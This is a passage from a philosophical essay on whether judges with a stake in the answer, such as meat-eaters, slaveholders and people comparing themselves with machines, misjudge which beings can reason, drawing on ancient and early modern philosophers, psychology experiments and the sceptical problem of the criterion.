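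The Epicureans had a stronger version of step 3. In the first book of *On Abstinence*, Porphyry reports their argument that sheep and oxen would become harmful if people let them multiply, the oxen because of their strength and the sheep because they would eat the food that the earth grows for people. This argument has some force for wild herds, but farmers could breed fewer of both animals. The Epicureans also argued that justice doesn't extend to animals because people and animals can't agree not to kill each other. If such an agreement were possible, they said, it would be good to extend justice to animals.

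Plutarch eventually gave up part of Autobulus's position. *Plutarch on the Question of Justice for Animals* describes his retreat late in life from his earlier defence of animals. In his *Life of Cato the Elder*, he writes that we naturally apply law and justice only to humans, though our kindness may extend to animals.

### Descartes and the suspicion of crime

The best-known remark of this kind is in Descartes's *Correspondence*, in his letter to Henry More of 5 February 1649. He says that his opinion is more favourable to people than cruel to animals. In Cohen's translation, published in *Descartes and Henry More on the beast-machine* (1936), the opinion absolves everyone but the superstitious followers of Pythagoras "of any suspicion of crime, however often they may eat or kill animals".

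Descartes made this remark in reply to an accusation, which weakens the case for reading it as a confession. More had written to him in December 1648 that none of his other opinions was as repugnant as his view of animals, which More called "deadly and murderous". The remark comes at the end of Descartes's reply, after his arguments, and he presents it as a consequence of his view, not a reason for it. He had also held something like the view for a long time. Cohen finds an early form of it in a note Descartes wrote at twenty-three, in which the perfection of some animal actions made him suspect that animals have no free will.

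More thought that Descartes's ulterior motive was to prove that human souls are immortal, and that it had nothing to do with meat. If no body can think, anything that thinks must have a separate substance that can outlast its body, and so must beasts if they think. Descartes's reply partly supports this, because he says it is more probable that worms, flies and caterpillars move like machines than that they all have immortal souls. In the *Discourse*, he had written that, apart from denying God, no error leads weak minds further from virtue than supposing that the souls of beasts are like ours.

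Here, as in the Stoic dilemma, a philosopher rejects the belief that animals think because it leads to a conclusion he finds unacceptable. More was happy to accept the conclusion, as he thought Plato and Pythagoras had, and asked why Descartes preferred lifeless machines to immortal beasts. But More was not neutral either, since Cohen describes him as a Neoplatonist who believed souls filled the universe, down to the plants.

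Descartes's physics gave him a reason to deny animals souls that did not depend on anyone's hopes for the afterlife. He thought that nerves, muscles and the fluids he called animal spirits could produce every animal movement, as they do in a person having convulsions, and that if people can build moving machines, nature can build better ones. But *Brute to the Brutes* points out that explaining an animal's movements mechanically does not strictly entail that it has no soul. The physics made a soul unnecessary for explaining what dogs do, but Descartes still needed his argument from speech, and perhaps his worry that caterpillars would have immortal souls, to make its absence seem likely.

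### Slaves by nature

We know that people can reason, so the times when people doubted the reason of others can show whether judges who stood to gain got the answer wrong. The debate over animals can't show this as easily, because people still disagree about whether an ox reasons.

Aristotle says in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. Such a person shares in reason enough to recognise it in others, but does not have it himself and cannot deliberate at all. Women, he says, have the ability to deliberate but without authority, and children have it in an undeveloped form. Aristotle had an obvious stake in this view, since his will, which Diogenes Laertius preserves, disposes of several slaves. He also says in the *Politics* that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, which is similar to the Stoics' claim that life would be impossible without animals.

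Aristotle offered no workable way to tell who was a slave by nature. He thought nature meant to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, but admitted that it often failed. He also admitted that war could enslave people who were not slaves by nature. A Greek applying the theory therefore had little evidence of who was a natural slave except who was already enslaved.

His practical advice also fits badly with the theory. He says that masters should reason with slaves and not just give them orders, and that it is best to offer all slaves their freedom as a reward. He was evidently relying on abilities that his theory denied them, since a reward years away would not influence someone who could not deliberate about his future. In his will, Aristotle frees some of his slaves and provides for the release of others when they deserve it.

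### Valladolid

Eighteen centuries later, Spaniards used Aristotle's theory to defend their conquests in the Americas. In 1550 King Charles V suspended new conquests and summoned a panel of theologians and lawyers to Valladolid to consider whether Spain could justly make war on the Indians before preaching to them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated the *Politics* into Latin, argued that it could, and Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapas, disagreed. They spoke to the panel separately, in sessions that continued into 1551.

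Sepúlveda also cited the Indians' practice of human sacrifice and the duty to spread Christianity, but part of his case was that they were naturally inferior in judgement and ought to obey wiser people. In a dialogue written a few years earlier, he dealt with their skill in crafts by remarking that bees and spiders also make things no human industry can imitate. The scholastics had explained spiders' webs by instinct, and Sepúlveda applied the same lower explanation to people who had built cities and kept written records. He conceded that their towns and trade showed they were not bears or monkeys wholly without reason. He later insisted that he had wanted the Indians under Spanish rule, not enslaved.

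Unlike Sepúlveda, who had never crossed the Atlantic, Las Casas had lived among the Indians for decades. He accepted Aristotle's framework but denied that the Indians lacked reason. He argued that people without reason must be as rare as other freaks of nature, so they could not make up whole nations. He also compiled an enormous account of Indian farming, building, government and religion to show that the Indians met Aristotle's requirements for a good community.

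The colonists gained a great deal from the view that Las Casas opposed. Many held an *encomienda*, a grant that entitled them to the labour or tribute of particular Indian communities. Sepúlveda held none, but in 1554 the town council of Mexico City voted to send him jewels and clothing worth two hundred pesos, partly to encourage him in future. Las Casas had given up his own grant in Cuba in 1514, so he judged against his own interest, and he was right. Even after giving up his grant, he made much the same mistake about Africans when he proposed in 1516 that African slaves be sent to the colonies to spare the Indians. He later bitterly regretted the proposal.

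The panel seems never to have agreed on a joint verdict. Its members served a king who depended on American silver, yet they did not simply find for Sepúlveda, which is some evidence that judges with a stake in the outcome can still hesitate.

### Phillis Wheatley and the law against writing

In 1761 a slave ship brought a girl of about seven from West Africa to Boston, where John Wheatley bought her for his wife. The family named her Phillis after the ship and taught her to read and write. In 1773 a London publisher published her *Poems on Various Subjects, Religious and Moral*. Publishers did not ask white poets to have others vouch for their authorship, but her book opens with a statement by eighteen prominent men of Boston, including the governor of Massachusetts, assuring the public that they believe she wrote the poems.

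According to the statement, "some of the best judges" had also examined her. The literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. has described the eighteen men gathering in a room to question her. The literary scholar Joanna Brooks and several historians doubt that they met, since no record of a meeting survives and the men could have signed the statement separately. Either way, the signers were men whose word would count with readers who doubted that an African could write verse.

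John Wheatley, one of the eighteen men who attested that Phillis Wheatley wrote her poems, was her owner. He told the truth, although he had a stake in the verdict because her success brought credit to his household. Readers had reason to discount his word, but they could not infer from his interest that someone else had written the poems.

Most slaves had no such opportunity. In 1740, a few months after a slave uprising on the Stono River, South Carolina passed a law that fined anyone who taught a slave to write or employed one as a scribe. The stated reason was that letting slaves learn to write could lead to "great inconveniences". The men who made this law ruled over the people whose abilities they judged, and they could largely decide which of those people would ever be able to give written evidence of their abilities.

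A law against teaching slaves to write makes a slave's inability to write nearly worthless as evidence that he lacks reason. Suppose that under the law only 2 in 100 slaves could write, and that no being without reason could write at all. Finding that a particular slave could not write would then multiply the odds that he had reason by 0.98, barely changing them. The law is better evidence of what the legislators believed. They would have had no reason to ban the teaching unless they thought slaves could learn, whatever they said about African minds on other occasions.

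Thomas Jefferson, who owned several hundred people over his lifetime, set harder tests. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he called black people much inferior to whites in reason, because he thought scarcely one of them could follow Euclid's geometry. He dismissed Wheatley by saying that religion had produced her but "could not produce a poet". Very few of the slaves he knew could have seen a copy of Euclid, and most white Virginians could not have followed it or written good verse either. He put forward his conclusion only as a suspicion, but he did not ask what would have happened if someone had taught his slaves geometry, though he could have arranged this himself.

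### What people wanted besides meat and labour

In all of these human cases, the mistaken verdict suited the people in charge, as we should expect if interest distorts judgement. But the cases are not a random sample, because historians remember them for verdicts that were wrong and harmful. They show that people with a stake have made enormous errors about who can reason. They don't show how often this happens or that the stake was the only cause.

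David Hume thought it obvious that animals reason, but his theory of justice still allowed him to eat them. He boasted in a letter of 1769 that nobody could beat him at cooking beef and cabbage or old mutton. Although he granted reason to animals, he wrote in a notorious footnote to his essay "Of National Characters" that he suspected black people were naturally inferior to whites. He had heard of a learned Jamaican, evidently the Latin poet Francis Williams, and supposed that people admired him for slender accomplishments, "like a parrot, who speaks a few words plainly". Descartes had explained away a magpie's speech in much the same way.

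Another reason the interest in eating meat is hard to assess is that nearly everyone shared it. Suppose 95% of philosophers who denied reason to animals ate meat, as did 90% of those who granted it. Learning that a philosopher ate meat would then multiply the odds that he denied reason to animals by only about 1.06. People whose opinion changed after they gave up meat or took up farming would be more useful evidence, but ancient and medieval sources rarely contain enough detail about anyone's life to identify them.

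Some philosophers also had other uses for their views on animal reason. Augustine's argument from mastery supported his account of sin, so he would have wanted its conclusion even if he had never eaten meat. He still had a stake in the matter, but an interest in food would explain little of it.

Porphyry, by contrast, had an interest in concluding that animals reason, because he wanted philosophers to give up meat. He wrote *On Abstinence* to win a friend who had gone back to eating meat back to a life of contemplation. According to Press (2020), that life demanded radical self-control and freedom from the impurity that meat brings. Porphyry's case did not depend on animals having reason, though, because he thought that meat disturbs the soul of the person who eats it, which would be so even if animals could neither feel nor reason.

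### Cavalieri's catalogue

In *The Ruses of Reason*, Paola Cavalieri, an Italian philosopher and advocate for great apes, catalogues problematic claims that philosophers have made with the "more or less avowed goal" of excluding animals from moral protection. She sorts them by defect into falsehoods, appeals to authority, inconsistencies, ambiguities, one-sided examples and absurdities.

Several of her examples are damaging. Arthur Schopenhauer condemned cruelty to animals but excused eating them, claiming that people in the cold North could not survive without meat, although Britain already had a vegetarian movement. Though he sympathised with animals, he was repeating step 3 of the Stoic dilemma. Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger both used bees to illustrate the gap between humans and animals, when a chimpanzee would have been a much harder case. Jean-Paul Sartre explained what is special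 about human beings by comparing them with a paper-knife. According to Porphyry, Chrysippus held that a pig's soul works like salt, keeping the meat fresh until people are ready to eat it.

Cavalieri also quotes a letter of 1678 in which Gottfried Leibniz says that if he allowed that beasts have souls, he would have to find a place for those souls after death and condemn both eating animals and the "tyranny" that people exercise over them. He later decided that animals do have souls but never really die, because what looks like death is only a change to a smaller form. Cavalieri calls this a way out. The letter shows the stakes as clearly as anything in Descartes, but her reading of the later doctrine is less convincing, because Leibniz thought that human beings do not completely perish either and did not conclude that people may eat one another.

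Cavalieri's criticism of Immanuel Kant is also open to question. Kant held that we have no duties to animals themselves, but should treat them well because cruelty to them could make us cruel to people. Cavalieri replies that either the resemblance between animals and people matters morally, in which case we owe something to animals, or it does not, in which case cruelty should not spread from one to the other. But a habit can spread through a resemblance that has no moral importance. A boy who enjoys smashing lifelike dolls may become rougher with other children, even though nobody owes the dolls anything. Kant therefore did not contradict himself here, though he may well have been wrong about animals.

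The larger problem is that Cavalieri looked for bad arguments on one side. Someone could easily compile a similar catalogue from the other. It could include Autobulus's inference from mad dogs, which fails if rabies simply damages the brain, and several of Porphyry's claims, such as that the Indian hyena calls people out of their houses by name and that we might all understand animals if a dragon licked our ears. If bad arguments are about equally common on both sides, finding many on one side tells us little about that side's motives. A fairer survey would collect every argument from a given period and ask readers to grade the reasoning without knowing which conclusion it was meant to support.

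Richard Sorabji's experience partly answers this worry, because he had not set out to find bad arguments. The review *Sorabji, Animal Minds and Human Morals* quotes him as saying that he began reading with a purely historical interest, and that "the badness of the arguments" for a major difference between animals and people convinced him there was a real moral problem. He also read the defenders of animals, so his impression is worth more than a list of bad arguments. But it is still one scholar's impression, and he gives no count.

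Critics can also be too quick to see self-interest in conclusions that favour human beings. *Contemporary Debates on the Status of Animals* (2005) takes up Martha Nussbaum's complaint that our judgements about animals are full of "self-serving inconsistency", and extends it to the philosopher Tom Regan, one of the best-known advocates of animal rights. Regan wrote that if a lifeboat could not hold everyone, the people aboard should throw a dog overboard before a normal human being, and a million dogs if necessary, because a person loses more by dying than a dog does. This view may be a prejudice, and it is hard to reconcile with his claim that people and dogs have equal inherent value. But Regan wanted people to stop farming, eating and experimenting on animals, so a wish to go on using them is unlikely to explain his mistake, if he made one.

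## Experiments on people who judge other minds

Meat-eating has been so common that a philosopher's diet is little evidence of why he denied reason to animals. Psychologists can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people a stake in the verdict and others none. If the two groups then judge the same animal differently, by more than chance would explain, the stake or something that came with it must have caused the difference.

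### Beef, nuts and cows

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, had people eat either dried beef or dried nuts. They then asked them about their moral concern for animals in general, and about the moral status and mental states of a cow. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals and gave the cow a lower moral status.

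Eating beef affected judgements of the cow's mind only indirectly. It shifted another judgement, and people whose judgement had shifted also tended to credit the cow with less capacity to suffer. This is weaker evidence than a plain difference between the groups, because the experiment randomly assigned who ate beef but not whose opinions changed.

*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies of how Australian students judge animal minds. In the first, 71 students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten capacities such as pain, memory and planning, and said whether they would eat each one. The 63 who were not vegetarians were less willing to eat the animals they rated higher for mind. The correlation was −0.42, where 0 would mean no connection and −1 a perfect inverse one. But people may simply prefer to eat animals that they already believe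 have limited mental capacities.

In the second study, 66 meat-eating students looked at a picture of a cow or a sheep and read that it would spend most of its time eating grass in other paddocks. They rated it from 1 to 7 on 15 mental capacities. After five minutes on an unrelated task, they saw and rated the other animal, which they read would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets as meat. The average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the one going to slaughter. However, the grazing animal always came first, so some of the drop might have come from rating a second animal.

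The third study is the best, and it deals with this problem. Each student first rated a cow or a sheep on 18 capacities, which now included thinking and reasoning. Later the students learned that they would write an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, and then taste some food. Half expected to taste the meat they were writing about, and half expected apples. They all wrote with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat on the table. While the experimenter went to fetch plates, they rated the second animal, the one whose meat was on the table.

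Ratings fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students expecting to eat meat but hardly moved, from 4.40 to 4.38, among those expecting apples. All the students had rated two animals and written the same essay, so neither tiredness nor thinking about slaughter explains the difference. Eight of the original 128 students dropped out because they did not want to eat meat, but they left before learning their group, so their departure did not make the groups unequal. What the students expected to eat accounted for about 6% of the variation in how much their ratings changed.

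In this experiment, the appetite for meat came before the low opinion of animals, as Porphyry suspected. Bastian and colleagues explain the drop in ratings by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, which people can relieve by changing the beliefs. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. The students who lowered their ratings most also reported slightly less bad feeling, but the correlation was only −0.19, and students were not randomly assigned to lower their ratings.

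The result gives a reason to distrust how some of the students reached their answers, because expecting to eat meat is not evidence about a sheep's mind. It does not show that the students expecting meat were wrong. Nobody knows what score a sheep should get on a seven-point scale, so their average of 4.03 might be closer to the truth than the apple group's 4.38. The apple group was also hardly neutral, since its members had agreed to eat meat if asked.

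Bastian and colleagues combined eighteen items into one score, including thinking and reasoning as well as hunger, hearing and joy. The averages therefore also don't show whether the students rated the sheep's reasoning lower or only its capacity to suffer.

### How large the effect is

In 2022 Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, a team led from Hong Kong, repeated the first two studies with 1,000 people recruited online in the United States, of whom 959 remained after exclusions (*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, 2024). Their plan was reviewed and accepted before they collected any data, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the best result.

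Both findings replicated. The correlation between mind and edibility was −0.45, close to the original. The animal bound for slaughter scored 4.66 and the grazing animal 4.81. The effect size *d*, which is the difference divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original study.

The figure of 0.30 makes the effect sound larger than it is, because it is measured against how much the change varied from person to person. People's ratings of the animals themselves varied far more, and measured against that variation the effect was about 0.15. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who rated the animal for slaughter would give a lower rating than a different random person who rated the grazing one about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. A shift of this size will rarely turn a firm yes into a no, though it could sway people who were undecided.

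The replication also kept the original order, with the grazing animal first, and left out the five-minute task in between. So it shows very reliably that ratings drop, but not that the abattoir is the only reason. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the study that separated the two explanations, which used roast meat and apples and tested 120 students at one university.

Across the 32 animals, those credited with more mind were judged less edible. But across the 959 people in Jacobs and colleagues' larger sample, the correlation was only −0.06, so people who credited animals in general with rich minds were hardly less willing to eat them. Jacobs and colleagues also mention earlier work by Possidónio and colleagues, who found no link between mind and edibility in a set of animals made up largely of mammals and birds. The link may depend a good deal on including animals like prawns, which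 people readily eat and credit with very little mind.

A personal stake may not be necessary to change how people judge an animal's mind. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) had people read about an animal in a distant country. They varied whether the animal counted as food there, whether it was killed and whether humans were responsible for its death. Calling it food was enough to lower its perceived capacity to suffer, although the readers were presumably never going to eat it. Killing and human responsibility made no such difference. A label can therefore produce some of the effect that seems to come from a personal stake. It can't explain the difference between the roast meat and apple groups, though, because both had written about the animal as food.

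The judges in all these experiments were students or paid volunteers with no special knowledge of animals. A zoologist knows more about sheep and has colleagues who will object if she ignores the evidence. She might also have a stronger personal interest in the answer, for example if her research depends on experiments that would have to stop if animals were credited with greater mental abilities. We can't tell from these studies whether her knowledge and colleagues would influence her judgment more than that interest would.

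### Pigs, tapirs and trablans

The studies so far concern what people believe about an animal. Someone with a stake in the verdict can also reach the one they want by accepting that the animal is clever but deciding that cleverness counts for less.

Let B stand for how intelligent somebody believes an animal to be, w for the weight he gives to intelligence, and a for what he would grant that kind of animal anyway. His verdict V on its moral standing is then roughly

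V = a + wB

An interest in eating the animal might lower B, w or a. A lower B means a changed belief about the animal, and a lower w means a changed standard. A lower a means neither, only that the animal starts with less, however clever it is. The final verdict alone isn't enough to tell which of the three changed.

Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, tested whether an animal's intelligence affects its moral standing by telling people how intelligent it was. Their first experiment used an invented species, the trablans, which scientists had supposedly discovered on another planet. Of 59 Americans, 31 read that trablans used tools, learned rules and memorised patterns to get food, and the other 28 read that they could do none of this. Both groups then read that one of the scientists had suggested eating trablans, although there was already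 enough food. In the first group 94% voted against hunting them, compared with 61% in the second. The first group also rated their moral standing higher, at 5.17 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.73. How much meat people ate made little difference. Intelligence therefore affected how people judged an animal they had never eaten and were unlikely ever to eat.

The second experiment compared trablans with pigs and with tapirs, pig-like animals that some people in Asia and South America eat. The final sample was 143 people living in Britain, all of whom ate pork, ham or bacon. Each read that one of the animals was either quite smart compared with dogs or inferior to them. Apart from the animal's name, the text was the same for all three. Participants rated the animal's intelligence, and on the next page learned that people ate it and increasingly farmed it for meat. They said how bad and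 how guilty they would feel about eating it. They then read how cruelly farmers often treated it, and said how bad and how guilty they felt about that treatment and how wrong it was to eat the animal. Piazza and Loughnan averaged these answers into a moral standing score from 0 to 100.

| Animal | Described as intelligent | Described as unintelligent | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
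|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 52.7 | 43.7 | 9.0 | −4.8 to 22.8 |
| Tapir | 78.3 | 62.2 | 16.1 | 2.3 to 30.0 |
| Trablan | 77.2 | 54.4 | 22.8 | 10.8 to 34.9 |

People who read that the animals were clever rated all three as about equally intelligent (5.55 out of 7 for pigs, 5.62 for tapirs and 5.44 for trablans). But the clever pigs had about 25 points less moral standing than the others, so their lower standing did not come from a lower opinion of their intelligence.

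Pigs' lower standing might still come from a and not from w, since Britons may grant pigs less than tapirs for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as being used to seeing them as food. To show that intelligence *counts* for less in pigs, we have to compare the differences in the table. Piazza and Loughnan point out that the difference is statistically significant for tapirs and trablans but not for pigs, and they conclude that intelligence had no impact on the standing of pigs. This doesn't follow, because the three intervals overlap a great deal. The direct test of whether the three differences are unequal (the interaction) gave p = .319, which means that differences at least this uneven would turn up about a third of the time if intelligence counted equally for all three.

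Beliefs also complicate the comparison, because people who read that pigs were stupid did not quite believe it. They rated pigs 2.83 for intelligence, compared with ratings of 2.21 for tapirs and 1.96 for trablans. The description therefore changed beliefs about pigs by 2.7 points, but beliefs about the other two animals by 3.4 or 3.5. Dividing the change in moral standing by the change in perceived intelligence gives a crude estimate of w, about 3.3 points of moral standing per point of intelligence for pigs, 4.7 for tapirs and 6.6 for trablans. The order is still the one Piazza and Loughnan predicted, but these estimates are even less certain than the differences they come from.

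The gap between tapirs and trablans suggests that familiarity matters, since the British eat neither. Readers know trablans only from the paragraph they are given, whereas a few people have met a tapir. Most people already have settled opinions about pigs, so one more paragraph will change them less. Testing an animal that the British know well but don't eat, such as the horse, would help to show whether familiarity or appetite explains the results.

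### John and his bacon

In the third experiment, Piazza and Loughnan asked only about pigs, to avoid the comparison between species. The sample was again British, with 117 people after exclusions. Half answered for themselves. The other half read about John, a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon and who comes across information about the intelligence of pigs while working on a project. They then said how John would feel and what he would think. As before, some participants read that pigs were cleverer than dogs, and the rest read the same text with the two animals' names swapped.

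People expected the evidence to matter a great deal to John. They predicted that he would rate the moral standing of pigs at 29.3 if he read that pigs were the less intelligent animal and 59.6 if he read that they were the more intelligent. People who answered for themselves gave ratings of 33.5 and 42.9. The gap was 30 points in the predictions for John and 9 points in people's own ratings, and this time the direct test did support a difference between the two effects (p = .018). Piazza and Loughnan found the same pattern among 168 people by combining two earlier experiments, though people in that comparison had not been randomly assigned to answer for John or for themselves.

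The effect was small, at nine points, and the second experiment had also found about nine for pigs. Averaging the two results gives roughly nine points, with a margin of error from about 0 to 18. It is therefore safer to say that intelligence counted for less when people judged an animal they ate than to say that it stopped counting.

The comparison with John has a weakness too. People had to predict what he *would* think, not what he ought to think, and they may be bad at it. Someone who reads that John has discovered surprising facts about pigs will probably assume that those facts will affect his view. If so, people overestimated how easily facts change minds, and were not applying a stricter standard to themselves. Asking a third group how much intelligence *should* matter to somebody in John's position would help to settle this.

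A later study used cows in place of pigs. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age*, adults again expected a cow's intelligence to change John's mind about eating hamburgers but not their own. Children gave the same judgements for John as for themselves. Perhaps they had not yet learned to ignore uncomfortable facts about the meat they ate, or perhaps they assumed that John thought as they did.

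None of these scores measures whether participants thought animals had reason. The pork-eaters readily agreed that pigs were intelligent when they had read good evidence of it, but they resisted the moral consequence. The Stoic dilemma depended on the premise that if animals have reason, we owe them justice. Faced with intelligent pigs, the Stoics would have had to deny the intelligence, while many of these participants seem to have given up the premise. This is better logic than the Stoics', even if the participants' motive was to keep eating pork.

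A stake in the answer may affect people's beliefs even when the evidence is clear. The experiment with three animals does not rule this out, because people rated the animal's intelligence before they saw the page that reminded them of farms and slaughter. People can also avoid the evidence. Piazza and Loughnan mention an unpublished study of 120 people in which those more committed to eating meat were less interested in reading scientific articles about the abilities of pigs (a correlation of −0.28). Their interest in articles about dogs was unaffected.

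### What becomes essential to being human

People also have a stake in what they think of machines, usually their pride. After the program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that conversation tended to turn to what machines still could not do. They wondered whether people were changing their criteria, as critics of the debate over Turing's game have alleged.

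*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports an experiment that used a list of twenty human attributes. AI shared ten of them, including using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love, seemed distinctive of human beings. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw the two sets this way. About 800 others then read an article on either advances in AI or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each of the twenty attributes was to being human.

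Readers of the article on AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than readers of the article on trees did. The result recurred in further experiments, including one that only told people AI was improving. Nearly 5,000 people took part altogether, according to Santoro and Monin's summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

The researchers had also predicted that people would play down the attributes that machines share, but participants considered logic and language as essential to being human as before. That counts against the simplest version of the charge, in which people drop a criterion once a machine has met it. Participants gave some attributes more weight without giving any others less. A judge who requires love as well as logic still makes the test harder for a machine, but does not deny that the machine is logical.

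Santoro and Monin asked about being human, and a trait can matter to that without being needed for reasoning. An animal can work out which box contains food without a sense of humour, for example. Wounded pride is also only one possible explanation of the results. After an hour's talk about cars, someone asked what is essential to a bicycle would probably think of the pedals before the wheels, since cars have wheels too, and pride would have nothing to do with it. To show that people change their criteria, experimenters would have to record what people count as a sign of reason while machines lack it, then ask the same people again after machines have acquired it. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, so some of the attributes they treated as distinctively human might now serve for such a test.

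Pride in being human evidently does not shape every comparison with machines, since such comparisons can also lower people's view of other humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which machines' social and emotional skills led people to credit them with something like a human mind. The same people then rated humans, particularly employees, as less human and treated them worse. The effect was weaker when the machines had abilities that no human has.

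Researchers have begun to look for a counterpart of the meat studies with robots. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) borrows a hypothesis from the research on meat, suggesting that people may deny human traits even to perfectly humanlike robots to feel better about giving them unpleasant work. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* found that deliberate harm to a robot had opposing effects on how much mind people saw in it, one direct and one indirect. Participants consistently doubted that the robot could feel much pain. That doubt may well be correct, and people who hold it have little guilt to relieve, so it is not surprising that the results are less clear than those for cows.

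### Judges who gain from a yes

People can also have a stake in attributing a mind. Bastian and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people credited animals with more mind when they felt in need of company. Chatbots also offer company. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, raises the possibility that some users will grow attached to AI systems and therefore ascribe consciousness to them. In *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) expect psychological, social and economic pressures to shape opinion about machines, as they have shaped opinion about animals. Both papers concern consciousness, which a machine might lack even if it reasons well, and neither prediction is supported by an experiment like the one with roast meat and apples. An experimenter could begin to test the effect of attachment by lending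 a companion chatbot to half of a group of volunteers for a month and then asking everyone to judge the same transcript.

Developers might benefit if the public sees a mind in their AI system when it causes harm. In an experiment with about a hundred people, *It's the AI's fault, not mine* compared participants led to see more mind in an AI system with a control group. Those led to see more mind placed more of the responsibility for a harm on the AI (*d* = 0.35) and less on the company (*d* = −0.34). Both results were only just significant in a one-sided test, and neither would have been significant in the more usual two-sided test. Even if the effect is real, it does not show that the possible benefit impairs a company's own judgement.

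Experts might also misjudge AI systems by seeing them as human. *Position* (2024), which criticises claims that AI systems are close to general intelligence, argues that AI researchers are under constant pressure to show that they understand their systems. Psychologists have linked the wish to master something unfamiliar with a tendency to see it as human. The argument is plausible, but the same pressure might lead a researcher to investigate how the system works, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans's performance.

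Developers can also have the opposite interest. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) claims that AI companies have strong incentives to train their models to deny being conscious, whether or not they are. The companies would then have a stake in the question and also be able to influence what their models say about it. If a model would deny being conscious whether or not it was, its denial is not evidence either way.

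## Whether a criterion set by an interested judge is circular

The experiments with roast meat suggest that having a stake can slightly shift how people judge an animal. Ancient sceptics argued more broadly that human beings cannot judge between themselves and other animals, because they are one of the parties. This objection would apply even to someone who had never wanted to eat an animal.

### Parties to the dispute

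The charge comes from Sextus Empiricus, who made it about the senses in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. Fish enjoy seawater, which is foul and poisonous to people, and beetles cannot stand the sweet oil that people like. Sextus asks which creature perceives these things as they really are. He replies that we humans are a party to the dispute, so we are "rather in need of a judge than competent to pass judgment ourselves" (translation from LibreTexts' *Pyrrhonism*).

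Sextus argues that a proof cannot settle the matter. If the proof is not apparent to us, we should not accept it. If it is apparent, it is another thing that appears true to a particular kind of animal, and the dispute is about whether to trust such appearances. We would have to believe the proof to use it, but also doubt it because it still needs proving.

People can, without circularity, use their own reasoning to judge whether dogs can draw inferences, because the question does not put human reasoning in doubt. Their reasoning becomes circular only when they use it to establish that human reasoning is the proper standard, or a better guide to the truth than whatever animals have. A Stoic would be arguing in a circle if he said that we should trust our own judgement over a dog's because we have reason.

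Sextus also complains about motives. He calls the Dogmatists, his name for philosophers who claim to have found the truth, "a self-loving class of men". He says they prefer themselves to other people as judges, and so beg the question before they start judging. Porphyry said much the same about the Stoics and animals. This complaint is independent of the complaint that people are judging a dispute they are party to, because even the most modest person would still be a party to a dispute between people and animals.

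Sextus concludes that we should suspend judgement, not that dogs judge as well as people do. This is little help to anyone defending animals, because a person who cannot judge the dispute cannot decide it in the animals' favour either. A critic might add that Sextus used human reasoning to reach this conclusion. He accepts this, and compares his sceptical formulas to the statement "All things are false", which cancels itself along with everything else. That makes him consistent, but he can then report only that the arguments on each side seem equally good to him, so a reader who finds one side better has no reason to suspend judgement.

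### Montaigne's wheel

Montaigne, writing during the civil wars between French Catholics and Protestants, remarks that a religious controversy needs a judge who leans to neither side, and that no such judge exists among Christians. He thinks the senses present the same difficulty. An old man can't fairly judge how things appear in old age because he is a party to the case, and the same is true of anyone who is young, healthy, sick, asleep or awake. A fair judge would have to be in none of these conditions, and Montaigne calls such a person "a judge that never was".

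He then describes a wheel in which judging between appearances requires an instrument, checking the instrument requires a demonstration, and checking the demonstration requires an instrument. Sextus had made the same point about a criterion and its proof. In the translation reproduced in Project Gutenberg's *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, he says that each depends on the other for support and "each is as untrustworthy as the other".

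The same problem of circularity arises for reason. Suppose someone proposes speech as the sign of reason. To check whether it is a good sign, she has to compare the beings that talk with the beings that reason, but she needs a sign to know which beings reason. She could support her choice of speech with an argument, that argument with another, and so on without end; she could simply assume that speech is a good sign; or she could argue in a circle. Sextus Empiricus lists these three outcomes, infinite regress, hypothesis and circular reasoning, among five general grounds for suspending judgement.

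Philosophers now call this the problem of the criterion. Floridi's *The Problem of the Justification of a Theory of Knowledge* traces it from Sextus through Montaigne to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who did the most to revive it in the twentieth century.

### Starting from clear cases

Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, divides the problem into two questions, what we know and how we decide whether we know it. The sceptic says that each answer requires the other first, so we can have neither. Those Chisholm calls methodists start with a criterion and use it to sort the cases. His example is John Locke, who held that knowledge must come from sense experience. Particularists start with clear cases and work out a criterion from them, as someone given apples already sorted into good and bad could work out how to tell them apart.

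Chisholm prefers particularism. He objects that a methodist begins with a sweeping generalisation and cannot say why he chose that one. He agrees with the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who said that he knew very well that he had a hand, and that any theory implying he didn't know this must be wrong.

A particularist about reason would start from cases such as a woman who works out which coat her keys are in, and a stone rolling downhill. A rule that denied reason to the woman or granted it to the stone would be a bad rule.

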